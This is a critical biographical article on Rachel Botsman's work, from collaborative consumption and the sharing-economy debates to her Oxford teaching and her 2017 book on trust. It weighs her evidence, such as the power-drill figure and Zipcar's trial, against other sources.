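# Rachel Botsman's career, from collaborative consumption to the study of trust at Oxford

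## Early career and the book What's Mine Is Yours (2010)

Rachel Botsman is a writer and speaker who teaches at Oxford University's Saïd Business School. She became known in 2010 for collaborative consumption, the idea that the internet lets people rent, borrow and swap many things they would otherwise buy. Since then she has written mostly about trust and how technology changes whom people trust.

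### Before 2010

Most of the record of Rachel Botsman's early career comes from her or from organisations promoting her talks. On her website, she says that she studied art at the Ruskin School, Oxford's art school. TTF's *Rachel Botsman*, a biography for a 2017 Australian conference, is consistent with this and describes an honours degree in fine arts from Oxford. The same biography states that she "attended Harvard University for her post-graduate studies", but gives no school, subject or degree. That wording could describe a short course as well as a master's, so it seems safer to treat Harvard as a period of study than as a qualification.

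Two sources describe her post at the Clinton Foundation differently. TTF says she "served as a Director on" the foundation, which sounds like a seat on the board. Great British Speakers, an agency that offers her as a speaker, says that early in her career she was director for the Alliance for a Healthier Generation, a programme against childhood obesity. The agency's version is more specific and perhaps likelier given her age at the time, but neither source gives dates.

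There is a little evidence beyond her biographies that Botsman worked as a consultant on brands and innovation. A Publishers Weekly reviewer of *What's Mine Is Yours* (2010) called her a business consultant, and her co-author, Roo Rogers, said in an interview that she had worked with him at the venture OZOlab. In her TEDxSydney talk on 22 May 2010, *The Case for Collaborative Consumption* (Botsman, 2010), she said she had lived in New York for ten years. She used the past tense, so she had moved to Sydney before that date. Her biographies are the only sources for her degree and her connections to Harvard and the Clinton Foundation.

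Rogers was an entrepreneur. In Carnegie Council's *Roo Rogers on Collaborative Consumption* (2011), he described working in South Sudan for UNICEF and Médecins du Monde, running a British television company that made documentaries, and then building OZOcar, a New York car service with a hybrid fleet and clients such as Goldman Sachs. By 2011 he was at Redscout Ventures, which started and invested in new companies. He said the book grew out of his and Botsman's own habits. When he changed apartments, he sold his surplus belongings on eBay, and the proceeds paid for the move. He and Botsman began counting such businesses, got to about 500, and tried to work out what they had in common. Rogers also said he was interested in building more of these businesses himself, so the book is best read as the work of advocates.

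### The idea

Harper Business published *What's Mine Is Yours: The Rise of Collaborative Consumption* in the autumn of 2010. Botsman and Rogers gave the name collaborative consumption to renting, lending, swapping, sharing, bartering and gifting organised through technology. (Journalists soon preferred "sharing economy", a term whose meaning became a dispute of its own.)

The American researchers Marcus Felson and Joe Spaeth had already used the phrase "collaborative consumption" in 1978, although Jill Allyn Peterson's *Meet the "collaborative" consumer* (2012) credited Botsman with coining it. Felson and Spaeth applied it to any event in which people consume goods or services while doing something together. Myriam Ertz's *« Consommation collaborative » ou la rencontre improbable entre organisations, communautés et individus* (2017) points out that this definition is broad enough to cover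 a meal with friends or a family's laundry. Felson and Spaeth wanted to know how people coordinate their routines in time and place, while Botsman and Rogers were interested in who owns things and who gets to use them.

Their central concept is idling capacity, the unused value of things people own. Botsman's example in the talk was the car, which she said costs $8,000 a year to run and stands idle for 23 hours a day. On those numbers the owner uses it about 4 percent of the time. She and Rogers sorted the businesses they had collected into three systems:

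- In a product service system people pay to use a thing without owning it. Members of Zipcar, the car-sharing company, rent its cars by the hour.
- A redistribution market moves used goods from people who no longer want them to people who do. On the website Swaptree, Botsman looked for a trade for her DVDs of the series *24* and found more than 59,300 items on offer, among them a copy of *Sex and the City* from a user in California.
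- Collaborative lifestyles are exchanges of less tangible things such as time, skills, money and space. The British scheme Landshare matched people who had spare garden with people who wanted to grow food.

The Swaptree case shows what the technology added. Barter requires each party to have what the other wants, a problem economists call the coincidence of wants. Such matches are rare among neighbours, but a computer can find one in a large database in about a minute. Swaptree would also print the postage label.

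The book gives four conditions for such a system to work. It needs critical mass, or enough goods and users that people find what they want, and it needs idling capacity to share. Users need some belief in the commons, the sense that what they contribute makes the whole more useful to everyone, including themselves. Strangers also have to trust one another. In the talk, Botsman also gave four reasons why the change was coming at that time: a renewed belief in community, online social networks, worry about the environment, and the recession after the 2008 crash.

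Trust was already the part that interested Botsman most. She told the Sydney audience that 99 percent of Swaptree trades succeeded, and that she could trust the Californian because he or she had completed 553 trades without a failure. She expected people's records on such sites to add up to "reputation capital", a measure of standing that might one day matter as much as a credit rating. Peterson doubted that this was trust at all, a good objection that the talk does not answer. She argued that if a swapper behaves well to avoid a bad rating, the website is enforcing accountability, whereas people need trust when nobody is enforcing anything.

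### The power drill

In her best-known example, Botsman asked who in the hall owned a power drill. According to the transcript, she said that it "will be used around 12 to 13 minutes in its entire lifetime". She said people need the hole, not the drill, and suggested renting one or renting out their own.

Nobody seems to have measured how long the average power drill is used in its life. The book gives a range of six to thirteen minutes. In a blog post, Rough Type's *Of drills and holes and Ronald Coase*, the writer Nicholas Carr traced the claim as far back as Alex Steffen, an environmental writer. In 2006 Steffen wrote that people use most power tools for only minutes a year. In February 2007 he wrote that the average drill "supposedly" runs for six to twenty minutes in its life, but he gave no source. A blogger at Birdhouse's *Spin Time* (2007) noticed the missing source within weeks.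 Carr asked Steffen for it and had not received a reply when he published. He also observed that thirteen is the midpoint of six and twenty, which may be the only basis for the seemingly precise figure.

Even if the thirteen-minute figure is right, total drilling time is the wrong measure for someone choosing between renting and buying a drill. The choice depends on how many separate occasions they need it. Thirteen minutes could be one afternoon of putting up shelves, or a dozen Saturdays with a hole or two drilled on each.

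The journalist Sarah Kessler (2015), in *The "Sharing Economy" Is Dead, And We Killed It*, got the prices of buying and renting a drill from Ron J. Williams, founder of the rental site SnapGoods. A drill cost $30 to buy or $15 to rent for the day, and collecting a rented one took perhaps 25 minutes each way. The renter therefore saves $15 for 50 minutes of travel, or $18 an hour. If returning the drill takes a second round trip, the saving falls to $9 an hour, and a second rental eliminates it. Borrowing a neighbour's drill for free would save only $18 an hour for the same two trips. Williams noted that Amazon could deliver a new drill in New York within the hour.

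The start-ups ran into roughly this. Kessler went through a list of neighbourhood-sharing sites founded between 2007 and 2010 and found one survivor, NeighborGoods, with about 42,000 registered users and fewer than 10,000 active ones. SnapGoods had signed up about 100,000 people before it closed. At Neighborrow, a partner challenged the founder, Adam Berk, to get three of the site's thousands of members to complete a transaction, and he could not. On SnapGoods and NeighborGoods more people wanted to lend than to rent, which is what the prices would predict, since $15 a day is a fine return on a $30 drill and a poor deal for the other side. (Share Some Sugar, a similar site, had the opposite shortage.)

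In *The case of the power drill*, Tom Slee (2015), a critic of the sharing economy, concluded that the internet is a means of communication, whereas the main problem in finding a drill was convenience. He admitted that he too had assumed the model had some merit and had not questioned its usefulness hard enough. Carr makes a related argument from the economist Ronald Coase, who explained the existence of firms by the costs of arranging each transaction in a market. Sharing a drill means agreeing terms, finding out who has it, collecting it and resolving disputes when it breaks. Owning one avoids all of that, and an idle drill is available when its owner wants it.

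Botsman had said that technology makes sharing "frictionless and fun". It did make items easier to find, but people still had to travel to collect them. The concept of idling capacity may still hold, but this suggests that idleness alone predicts little and that an item's price must be high relative to the trouble of sharing it. Cars meet this condition far more easily than drills do. Cameras and electronics rented well on SnapGoods. One founder Kessler interviewed had paid $90 to rent a power washer from a shop seven miles away, so a neighbour's machine would have been a real saving for him.

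### Zipcar's trial

Botsman's other main piece of evidence concerned cars. She told the audience that in 2009 Zipcar persuaded 250 self-confessed car addicts in 13 cities to hand over their keys for a month. They walked, cycled and took public transport, and used a Zipcar only when they had to. Together they lost 413 pounds in weight. Her favourite statistic was that 100 of the 250 "did not want their keys back", and she concluded that they had lost the urge to own.

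The numbers match the company's announcement, reprinted in The Auto Channel's *Zipcar Wraps Up Month-Long Program, Reveals Results of the 2009 Low-Car Diet* (2009), but her description of them goes further. Zipcar reported that 100 participants "planned to stay car-free". They stated this intention to the company running the promotion, at the end of a summer month. Some no doubt followed through, and Zipcar named a couple in Portland, Oregon, who were selling two cars, but it gave no total for cars sold. The weight loss averaged a little over a pound and a half per person, which is less startling than the combined figure.

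A trial like this can show that some car owners are able to live without their car for a month, and that a good share of them like it. Its results may not apply to car owners in general, because the participants had volunteered, and people already thinking of selling a car are the most likely to sign up. It also can't isolate the effect of car sharing. Zipcar had no comparison group, and according to Auto123 it gave the Toronto participants transit passes, a trial gym membership, a pair of shoes and a chance to win a bicycle. The participants also avoided Zipcars for most of the month, so if anything the trial tested buses and bicycles. The Auto Channel (2010) reported that when Zipcar repeated the trial in 2010, 62 percent said they planned to carry on, which is a higher figure but has the same weakness.

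Better evidence than the Low-Car Diet existed by the time of the talk. In March 2010, Martin, Shaheen and Lidicker published *Carsharing's Impact on Household Vehicle Holdings*, a survey of 6,281 members of North American car-sharing organisations, including Zipcar. The average number of cars per household fell from 0.47 before joining to 0.24 at the time of the survey, mostly because households with one car gave it up. The researchers estimated that each shared vehicle replaced 9 to 13 private ones, counting cars that members put off buying. This survey also had no comparison group, the companies sent out the invitations, and members had to recall how they had lived before joining. About 58 percent of the respondents had no car when they joined, so for many of them the service meant gaining access to one. Still, members reported actually giving up cars, which fits Botsman's argument.

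Ertz questions whether Zipcar is collaborative. She finds it hard to say how a company that owns a fleet and rents it out differs from Hertz, or from Avis, which bought Zipcar in 2013. She would count a system as collaborative only if consumers can supply goods as well as use them.

### Reception in 2010 and 2011

Early reviewers liked the book and did not test its evidence much. Publishers Weekly described it as part cultural critique and part practical guide, with "a wealth of information" for consumers rethinking their relationship to things. In a review also titled *What's Mine Is Yours*, Giselle Carr (2011) took the book as a reason to change the whole system of consumption, not just individual habits. The talk circulated alongside the book, and *Collaborative Consumption*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, repeated its argument, including the Swaptree example, without disputing it.

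The press took up the term quickly. Nicholas John (2013), in *Sharing, Collaborative Consumption and Web 2.0*, searched major newspapers from May 2010 to April 2012 and found 63 articles that discussed collaborative consumption in some depth, all but four of which mentioned technology. He thought the book's complaints about consumerism were familiar. He also pointed out that Botsman and Rogers write that anthropologists believe sharing is hardwired in humans, but cite no anthropologist who believes it. Companies used the term too. Zipcar, whose promotion Botsman had used as evidence, presented itself as a leader in "Collaborative Consumption" in a 2011 announcement of its next Low-Car Diet.

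In 2011, TIME magazine included collaborative consumption in a list of ten ideas that would change the world, the mention that has lasted longest in Botsman's biographies. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that TIME had also named it a top trend of 2010 that December. Botsman's website puts the 2011 list under honours and awards, and Great British Speakers says she was "named in" it, although TIME was choosing ideas. Its choice was a forecast, made while most of the drill-sharing sites were still open.

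## The Collaborative Lab and the argument over the sharing economy, 2010 to 2016

Botsman was promoting collaborative consumption in person before TIME put it on its list. In late October 2010 her book tour reached San Francisco. Lauren Capelin, who had met her in Sydney six months earlier and then come to work with her, ran an event with her there at a co-working space. The speakers included Brian Chesky, co-founder of the home-rental site Airbnb, then two years old, and John Zimmer, co-founder of the carpooling company Zimride, which later became Lyft. Capelin recalled in Griffith Review's *Rebooting the sharing economy* (2019) that the event barely drew thirty people. (She partly blames baseball, since the San Francisco Giants were playing in the World Series that night.)

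### From book tour to consultancy

Botsman had given up a job to do this work. At a public discussion in Sydney, transcribed in Grattan Institute's *The collaborative economy?* (2015), she said she used to work for President Clinton and that her parents thought her an idiot for leaving. That sounds more like a staff job than a seat on his foundation's board.

Capelin describes the next five years as a tour of Europe, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific. She built a network of "global curators" in more than forty cities, who told her and Botsman about local start-ups. The curators also often lobbied local officials on behalf of sharing platforms, especially those whose legal position was unclear. Botsman said openly in her TEDGlobal talk of June 2012, *The currency of the new economy is trust* (Botsman, 2012), that after finishing the book she had decided to try to turn the idea into a global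 movement.

The movement took a while to reach people in power. April Rinne, who became chief strategy officer of Botsman's consultancy, asked everyone she met at Davos in January 2013 whether they had heard of the "sharing economy". Ninety percent said no and another 5 percent thought she meant barter, she recalled in an article for the World Economic Forum (2017). Later that year she and others set up a working group on the subject within the Forum.

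The consultancy was called the Collaborative Lab. Burch reproduced its web text in *Collaborative Lab* in November 2014. The Lab offered companies and governments briefings on the collaborative economy, Botsman's wider term, which covers peer-to-peer production, finance and learning as well as consumption. It advised investors and entrepreneurs on whether a business model was viable and how to deal with regulation, and it helped cities plan local projects. Its main selling points were Botsman's frameworks and the network of curators, which it said spanned 30 countries. The text names no clients, so it is hard to judge what the advice achieved. The Lab also offered help to both governments and the businesses they regulate, while its curators argued for one side.

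NPR called the Lab an "innovation incubator" in May 2015, while KCRW's *April Rinne* calls it a strategic advisory firm. The second description fits better, because an incubator normally houses or funds young companies and everything on the Lab's list was advice.

The Collaborative Lab's start and end dates are uncertain. It was in business by November 2014, and NPR's biography still described it in the present tense six months later. HuffPost lists Rinne's post as a former one but gives no date. By 2017 at least one long biography of Botsman no longer mentioned the Lab, and Capelin's five years would have ended in about 2015. The Lab probably wound down around 2015.

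### The Collaborative Fund and the NRMA

Botsman also had a connection to a venture capital fund, the Collaborative Fund. Craig Shapiro, an entrepreneur and angel investor, explained in Collaborative Fund's *Backing the Shared Future* that he started it to invest in two themes, one of which was collaborative consumption. McFadden (2011), in *6 Million Dollar Collaborative Fund Launches*, put its size at $6 million that January.

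Her biographies call her a "founding partner" of the fund. A partner in a venture capital fund usually helps run it, and it is not clear that she did. Popova, in *Collaborative Fund*, calls the fund Shapiro's brainchild and lists Botsman in its "brain trust", along with a founder of YouTube and the head of the lending charity Kiva. Shapiro's launch post does not mention her, and neither does the announcement of a second, $33 million fund about three years later.

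The Australian trade publication GoAuto reports that Botsman "made seed investments" in Kickstarter, Lyft and TaskRabbit. The Collaborative Fund lists all three among its own early investments in its later announcement. Most likely, the fund bought the shares and Botsman had a stake of unknown size in the fund.

This matters because she praised these companies in public. In the 2012 talk she spent several minutes on TaskRabbit, called it and similar businesses "just brilliant", and cited Kickstarter as a marketplace centred on personal relationships. In a later interview, recorded in Russell's *Rachel Botsman on the collaborative economy*, she said that regulation should make sure Lyft and other rivals could compete with Uber in every market. She did not mention the fund on either occasion. The fund did not date its individual purchases, so it may not have owned part of TaskRabbit by June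 2012, and her biographies do mention her link to it. Even so, she could easily have disclosed the link in a sentence, and the audience would have had good reason to want to know.

In 2016 she joined the board of the NRMA, an Australian motoring association best known for roadside assistance. GoAuto called her "the first director nominated by members", which appears to be wrong. According to the association's annual report, NRMA (2017), the board appointed her on 21 September 2016 for a fixed two-year term. The confusion may come from a members' vote that year, which the NRMA described when a later director joined. The vote changed the constitution so that the board could appoint up to three directors. Botsman sat on its finance and investments committee and its data, digital and technology committee.

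GoAuto also calls her theory the basis for the growth of Airbnb, Uber, Lyft and TaskRabbit. But Airbnb and TaskRabbit were founded in 2008, two years before the book, so she was describing companies that already existed. Her influence on the NRMA is also hard to trace. In the year to June 2017 its board approved buying an interest in Divvy, a marketplace for unused parking spaces that she had praised in Sydney in 2015, but the vote may have come before she arrived.

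### Reputation capital

In the 2012 talk, Botsman tried to explain why strangers on these sites trusted one another and what that trust might be worth. She began with Sebastian Sandys, a London bookseller who had let rooms through Airbnb since 2008 and hosted more than 50 guests. His first guest saw a large mouse in the kitchen and promised not to leave a bad review if he got a cat, which he did. During the London riots of 2011, thirteen former guests asked whether he was all right before his mother rang.

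Botsman told the cat story to show that people can shape their reputations. The review system did get Sandys to deal with the mouse, which is a point in its favour. But the guest also agreed to keep a true and relevant fact from people considering booking after her. If bargains like this are common, ratings will overstate the quality of the rooms.

Her second example was TaskRabbit, where people post errands and workers bid to do them. One worker, Chris Mok, aged 46, had lost his job as an art buyer at Macy's. More than 200 customers had given him an average rating above 4.99 out of 5, and he was making up to $5,000 a month. As his rating rose, he won more bids and could charge more. This is her best evidence that reputation has a cash value, but Mok had reached the site's highest level, and his earnings are little guide to what the other 4,000 workers made. TaskRabbit also put applicants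 through a four-stage interview, so customers were relying on the company's judgement as well as the reviews.

She then defined reputation as "the measurement of how much a community trusts you". Reputation capital, a term she had already used in 2010, is the worth of that reputation, meaning a person's intentions, capabilities and values, across different communities and marketplaces. This second definition adds the idea that a reputation can carry over from one marketplace to another. For comparison, she described moving from New York to Sydney and being unable to get a mobile phone plan because her credit history did not carry over. She argued that Sandys should not have to start from scratch if he begins selling second-hand books on Amazon.

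She then predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before anyone could run a search and see how a person had behaved in different settings. A "reputation dashboard" would bring together someone's reliability on TaskRabbit, cleanliness as an Airbnb guest and knowledge on the question-and-answer site Quora. There was plenty of data to draw on, since Airbnb alone had taken bookings for five million nights in six months. She named three start-ups working on this, Connect.Me, Legit and TrustCloud. She now expected reputation to become more powerful than credit history, not just equal to it.

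She was fairly careful about the limits. She rejected a single combined score because reputation depends on context, and a wonderful host may be unable to assemble IKEA furniture. She admitted that the plan might sound "a little Big Brother" and left the privacy problems unsolved. She also worried about "digital ghosts", trustworthy people who do little online and would have no record to show.

The dashboard did not arrive, and people still build up separate ratings on Airbnb, Uber and eBay, while lenders still look at credit histories. None of the three start-ups became a standard way to carry a reputation from one site to another. TaskRabbit did better. IKEA acquired it in 2017, according to the Computer History Museum's *Leah Busque*. The purchase suited IKEA because furniture assembly was the most common task on the site.

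Botsman's point about context probably explains much of this. If a host's ratings are of little use to a bookseller's customers, there is not much demand for moving them. Her example of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, suggests that people do use a reputation elsewhere when the same skill matters in both places. Users were putting their scores on their résumés, and recruiters were searching the site for talent. Commercial incentives are another likely obstacle. Jim Minifie, the economist who interviewed her in Sydney, worried that a dominant platform might stop sellers from using their reputation elsewhere. It would have a reason to, because a host who can take 200 good reviews to a rival can leave more easily.

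Her argument from a Pew Center survey was weaker. The survey found that active Facebook users were three times as likely as people who did not use the internet to think most people could be trusted. She took this as a sign that online trust would change how people trust one another face to face, but it could equally be that trusting people are more willing to join Facebook.

By 2015 she sounded more worried than hopeful about ratings. She told the Sydney audience that reputation systems concerned her more than pay did, and that unfair reviews might lead to a wave of defamation suits. She thought she had received unfair reviews herself, on both Airbnb and Uber. In 2012 she had said her next book would be about reputation capital. The book she published in 2017 was about trust more broadly, and it discussed China's social credit plans, which were a much darker version of the dashboard.

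### What counts as sharing

While Botsman was working on reputation, writers were arguing about what to call the field. Peterson had objected in 2012 that the words "collaborate" and "consume" contradict each other, since the first means to create something together and the second means to use it up. The popular alternative, "sharing economy", caused more trouble. Botsman had helped to blur the terms herself by treating collaborative consumption and the sharing economy as two names for one thing in Marketing Mag's *Why major brands and startups are joining the ‘collaborative economy’*. In 2013 she complained in the business magazine Fast Company that the sharing economy lacked a shared definition, and set out to separate the terms, with "collaborative economy" as the widest.

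Matthew Yglesias replied in Slate that December. He was glad she had tried, but thought the term "sharing economy" "deserves to die". He wrote that Zipcar does not help households own a fleet together, and that it used the term "car sharing" to avoid sounding like Hertz. He and his neighbour share a snow shovel because they share the stairs and the work of clearing them. Charging the neighbour for each trip up the stairs, he argued, would be the opposite of sharing. Yglesias liked most of these businesses and thought renting had a great future. But he suspected the name was useful to Airbnb, because governments tax and regulate hotels and might be more lenient with people who say they are only sharing.

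Russell Belk, an academic who studies consumer behaviour, argued that Botsman and Rogers's definition is too broad because it puts market exchange, gifts and sharing under one heading. He would limit "collaborative consumption" to cases in which people arrange to get or pass on a resource for a fee or some other compensation. Dropping the word "sharing" would answer Yglesias's complaint but not Belk's, because the definition would still cover both an hour in a Zipcar and a free sofa from a neighbour. People rent and give for different reasons, so a finding about renting may not hold for giving.

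In 2015, Botsman's position was much closer to her critics'. In *Defining The Sharing Economy* (Botsman, 2015), also for Fast Company, she asked whether Airbnb, Zipcar, Etsy and Uber were doing the same thing. That August she told the Sydney audience that critics were right to attack the term, because most of the businesses were renting, buying, selling or leasing. She had counted about 40 names for the field.

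Botsman defined the collaborative economy as one in which networks and marketplaces take over from large central institutions and technology draws value from underused assets. She used "sharing economy" for the part in which people actually share, as on BlaBlaCar, a French site where drivers offer seats on long journeys. In her scheme, peer-to-peer describes exchange directly between individuals, while in a business-to-consumer service, such as the Australian car-sharing company GoGet, the company owns the goods. She classed apps that only deliver something quickly, such as beer to an office, as on-demand delivery, outside all of these groups.

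Applied to three of the best-known companies, her tests give these results:

| Company | Does it unlock an idle asset? | Who owns the asset? | Is it sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Yes for a spare room, doubtful for a flat bought to let | The host | Only if the host is there and takes part |
| Zipcar | Not directly, since the company buys cars for the purpose | The company | Members take turns with a car but rent it from a firm |
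| Uber | Only if the driver would have owned the car anyway | Usually the driver | No, the driver makes the trip because a customer ordered it |

Airbnb is the hardest company to classify. Botsman told Russell that a host who is at home and shares dinner and local knowledge belongs to the sharing economy, but a "property magnate" renting out several homes does not. Slee, in *This Week in the Sharing Economy*, counted only 511 shared rooms among 9,527 Airbnb offerings in New York, or about 5 percent. Botsman's test would also admit a host who rents out a private room and cooks dinner for guests, so the proportion of offerings that meet it must be higher. How much higher depends on what hosts do, which listings don't show.

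Zipcar is an awkward case for Botsman because it supplied some of her main evidence in 2010 but fitted her widest category poorly by 2015, since a central company owns all the cars. Her tests also sort transactions better than companies, as she recognised when she told Russell that one company can fall under different labels. That may be useful to a city that wants one rule for people letting a spare room and another for landlords, but it is less useful for measuring the size of the sharing economy.

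The World Economic Forum's *Have we got the sharing economy wrong?* (2015) described her framework as the best available. The argument continued, however, and Miguel et al. later reported that scholars still had no common definition. In 2015 Thinkers50, an organisation that ranks management thinkers, gave Botsman its Breakthrough Idea Award for collaborative consumption. By then she was spending much of her time explaining which businesses the idea did not cover.

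### Work and regulation

In 2015 Botsman also faced the criticism that the platforms were bad for workers. She told Russell that she heard it daily, and that people who had found these ideas lovely on a small scale now assumed they were all about profit. She replied that most providers wanted this kind of work. In Sydney she divided them into three groups, and she wanted different rules for each. Professionals make a career of it, like a lawyer who leaves a firm to find clients online. "Flexors", who include parents at home, retired people and people with disabilities, cannot take a nine-to-five job. Moonlighters do it on top of a regular job.

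The division is sensible, and one of her figures supports it. She said the average Australian Airbnb host earned about $7,500 a year, which is extra money and not a living. Her evidence that providers were satisfied is weaker. When Russell asked whether they were still happy with what the platforms gave them, she answered "One-hundred percent", but she based this on conversations with people working on the platforms, which could easily miss those who had a bad time and left. She also said that providers did not want to be employees, but some clearly did, since drivers had brought the California case about Uber that she discussed in Sydney.

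She did make concessions. She feared that platforms were passing risks to individuals without explaining this, so a driver or host might not realise that they now carried liabilities a company used to bear. She told Russell that the field must not become "a cheap labor pool", and she wanted new protections for providers without making them employees. She also expected providers to start asking for shares in the companies they had made valuable. But she thought minimum rates and benefits were easy to fix, and said some bidding sites already blocked offers below the minimum wage. That seems too optimistic, because a minimum hourly rate does not cover the time a worker spends waiting for the next job.

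Botsman thought governments should first find out how well the platforms could police themselves through ratings, then write rules to fill the gaps. In her view, regulators who treated Uber as a taxi company would fall behind when it moved into deliveries. She advised established companies not to count on the law to save them. But she thought Uber and Airbnb were becoming monopolies, and she wanted competition law to keep rivals in the market. She hoped that blockchains, which are shared public ledgers of transactions, would eventually let drivers and passengers deal directly with each other.

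Minifie found the main gap in self-regulation. A guest can rate a host, but the neighbour downstairs, who has to live with the noise, cannot rate either of them. Botsman said she did not know how to solve this. Friends in New York had moved out of their building because of the coming and going, and an elderly woman had told her she no longer felt safe. She said Airbnb brought money into neighbourhoods, but she worried that it was turning homes into commercial assets.

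## Teaching at Oxford and the book Who Can You Trust? (2017)

Botsman was teaching at Saïd Business School by about the end of 2015. Soon after the Thinkers50 award, Russell introduced an interview with her by mentioning an MBA course on the collaborative economy that Botsman had designed and taught there. Her interest was already shifting from the marketplaces to why strangers were willing to use them, which became the subject of her second book.

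### Posts at Saïd Business School

Botsman's first Oxford title was a visiting one. Her entry in the 2017 Thinkers50 ranking lists her as a visiting lecturer. WNYC's *How Technology Has Changed Who We Trust*, a radio interview on the book's release, and a 2018 Aspen Ideas Festival listing both use "visiting academic". The Aspen listing also describes her as a lecturer. The two visiting titles probably refer to the same appointment.

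She then became the school's Trust Fellow. Champions Speakers, an agency that represents her, dates this to 2018, but it also dates both of her books a year too early, so the date may not be exact. She had the title by January 2020, when the Center for Humane Technology (2020) used it to introduce her on its podcast. Oxford's events listing also used it in March 2021. By April 2024, the school's profile listed her as an Associate Fellow.

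Rachel Botsman's website says that she "was" the first Trust Fellow and that she currently teaches leaders and entrepreneurs at the school. This is consistent with Great British Speakers, which calls her a former Trust Fellow. The later biographies don't make clear whether she still has a formal post. BlueSky Thinking's undated article *Rachel Botsman’s Guide to Trust, Technology, and the Future of Work* still calls her an Associate Fellow. Her 2026 World Economic Forum listing describes her as an author, artist and trust expert at her own company, and mentions Oxford only as the place where she created a course.

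None of these titles is a professorship. Saïd Business School's *Senior Fellow of Management Practice in Strategy (Scenarios and Foresight)*, a 2025 job advertisement, describes a senior post for people who combine teaching with practice. The post is permanent and full-time, requires a PhD and published work, includes research, and allows the holder to apply for the title of full Professor. An Associate Fellow is closer to a regular guest teacher. On the school's *People*, a page about its private equity work, the Associate Fellows are senior practitioners who contribute to programmes and help with case studies and lecture materials.

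"Trust Fellow" seems to be a title the school made for Botsman, and her biographies mention only teaching duties. Her profile lists no doctorate, and the two "journal articles" on it appeared in Harvard Business Review, a magazine for managers. According to the University of Oxford's current guidance, *Visitors*, a visitor receives no pay, normally stays for up to a year and does no work for the university. Botsman was teaching a course, so the word was probably used more loosely in her visiting title.

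### Courses

She has taught two MBA electives, The Collaborative Economy and Trust in the Digital Age. Great British Speakers says they were the world's first MBA courses on their subjects, which would be hard to check. *Trust is not being destroyed just changing form* (2023), an interview by ISACA, an association of technology auditors, makes the narrower and more plausible claim that she created Oxford's first course on trust in the digital world. She explained that courses already existed on blockchain and on the ethics of AI, but she wanted students to see how such changes were connected. She also thought most people use the word "trust" without knowing how trust works.

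Her executive teaching seems to have grown. An earlier copy of her Saïd profile lists the two electives and a contribution on trust and reputation to the Corporate Affairs Academy, a custom programme. The later profile adds a programme on bank governance, two online courses and the diploma in AI for business.

Saïd Business School's *Oxford Executive Diploma in Artificial Intelligence for Business* describes a part-time postgraduate qualification that takes a year and costs £33,900. Students come to Oxford for four modules, on technological disruption, big data and machine learning, AI in practice, and leadership. The average class has 60 people, with an average age of 42. The description does not name Botsman, so she may teach anything from a single session to much of a module.

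### From local to distributed trust

Botsman first set out the book's argument in a June 2016 TED talk, *We've stopped trusting institutions and started trusting strangers*. Gorenflo's *Rachel Botsman on How We've Stopped Trusting Institutions and Started Trusting Strangers* quotes the talk's two main claims, that technology lets people trust unknown people, companies and ideas, and that trust in institutions "is collapsing" at the same time. Penguin's *Who Can You Trust?* (2017) gives the book's publication date as 3 October 2017.

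In *Who Can You Trust?*, Botsman defines trust as "a confident relationship with the unknown". She explained in *The trust shift*, a Sydney Business Insights podcast interview about the book, that anyone deciding whether to trust has something they know and something they don't, such as a new person or a self-driving car. Risk lies on the line between the two, and trust lets people cross it. The definition helps explain why people try new things, but it describes only the person who trusts, who can be just as confident about a swindler as about an honest trader.

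She then divides history into three periods. At first trust was local, because people lived in small communities where everyone knew each other. Institutional trust came next, with contracts, courts and company brands that let people trade beyond their own community. The third kind, distributed trust, flows between strangers through platforms and networks. She adds that a new form need not replace the old ones. A farming community, for example, may handle some matters by local custom and take others to the new town court.

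*Who Can You Trust?* opens with Botsman's wedding in Massachusetts on 14 September 2008, the night Lehman Brothers collapsed. Guests who worked in banking kept checking their phones, and two or three had to leave for emergency meetings. She treats that day as the downfall of public trust in institutions, then lists many later scandals, including Volkswagen's emissions cheating and bribery at FIFA. Meanwhile, Airbnb had reached a value of $31 billion and Uber $68 billion. She asks why people who say they distrust bankers and politicians will share a ride with a stranger.

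This is less of a paradox than she suggests, because people can sensibly trust a driver and still think badly of banks. Survey respondents who are asked about bankers have to judge a whole profession, while a passenger needs to trust one driver for one journey, and a company keeps a record of it.

### The trust leap and the trust stack

A trust leap happens when someone takes the risk of doing something in a new way. Twomey's *Book review* gives the example of switching from buying from a friend to buying from a stranger online. A buyer who would never send money directly to the stranger will do so through Amazon, eBay or Alibaba. In Futures Podcast's *Trust Shift w/ Rachel Botsman*, Botsman said any organisation that wants people to try new things depends on trust leaps.

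The "trust stack" is her account of how people make the leap. They have to trust the idea first, then the platform and the company behind it, and only then the other person. A guest's first booking with Sebastian Sandys, the London Airbnb host from her 2012 talk, would go like this:

1. The guest has to accept that sleeping in a stranger's spare room is a reasonable thing to do. It helps if the new idea resembles an old one, here the bed and breakfast. Botsman's term for this is "strangely familiar".
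2. The guest has to believe that Airbnb will handle the payment properly and step in if the room does not exist.
3. The guest reads Sandys's profile and reviews and decides whether to stay with him in particular.

Twiselton adds in *Book Review* that people who have climbed the stack once are more likely to climb it again. On a second trip, the guest would probably skip the first two steps and go straight to the reviews.

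The stack is the most practical idea in the book, because it separates problems that need different remedies. Better reviews won't help a company whose customers find the whole idea creepy. The stack also shows a difficulty with the word "distributed", because its second layer is a company that sets the rules, holds the money and can remove either party, much like the institutions in Botsman's second period. She partly concedes this when she writes that internet giants pull some of the "invisible reins". Some trust may instead have moved from old institutions to new ones, which then vouch for strangers.

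Shortly before the Sydney interview, London's transport authority had refused to renew Uber's licence. Botsman read the decision as a demand that the company take more responsibility when a ride goes badly, not as an objection to ride-sharing. She agreed that platforms should do so, though she worried about overregulation. If passengers were trusting only their drivers, a regulator would have had little reason to go after the company.

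Botsman illustrates the third layer with a family story. When she was about five, her mother hired a nanny who seemed competent, reliable and even caring. The nanny turned out to be running a drugs ring in north London, and the police arrested Botsman's father after the nanny used the family's car to get away from an armed robbery. Botsman blames an "illusion of information", in which her parents thought they knew enough. She wondered whether they would make the same mistake today, when babysitting sites check certificates and driving records and, by her account, reject 75 percent of applicants. They might well, since such checks would catch a false certificate or a past conviction, but this nanny's employers had found nothing wrong with her work.

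### China's social credit plans

The book's darkest case is the Chinese government's plan for a social credit system by 2020. In the Sydney Business Insights interview, Botsman described it as a trust score that would be mandatory by that date and would be based on whether people paid their bills, what they bought and what they said. She was most frightened that a person's online comments might lower the scores of everyone linked to them. She said the authorities had just banned more than six million people from planes and fast trains because their trust was "too low", and she thought the penalties did not fit the offences.

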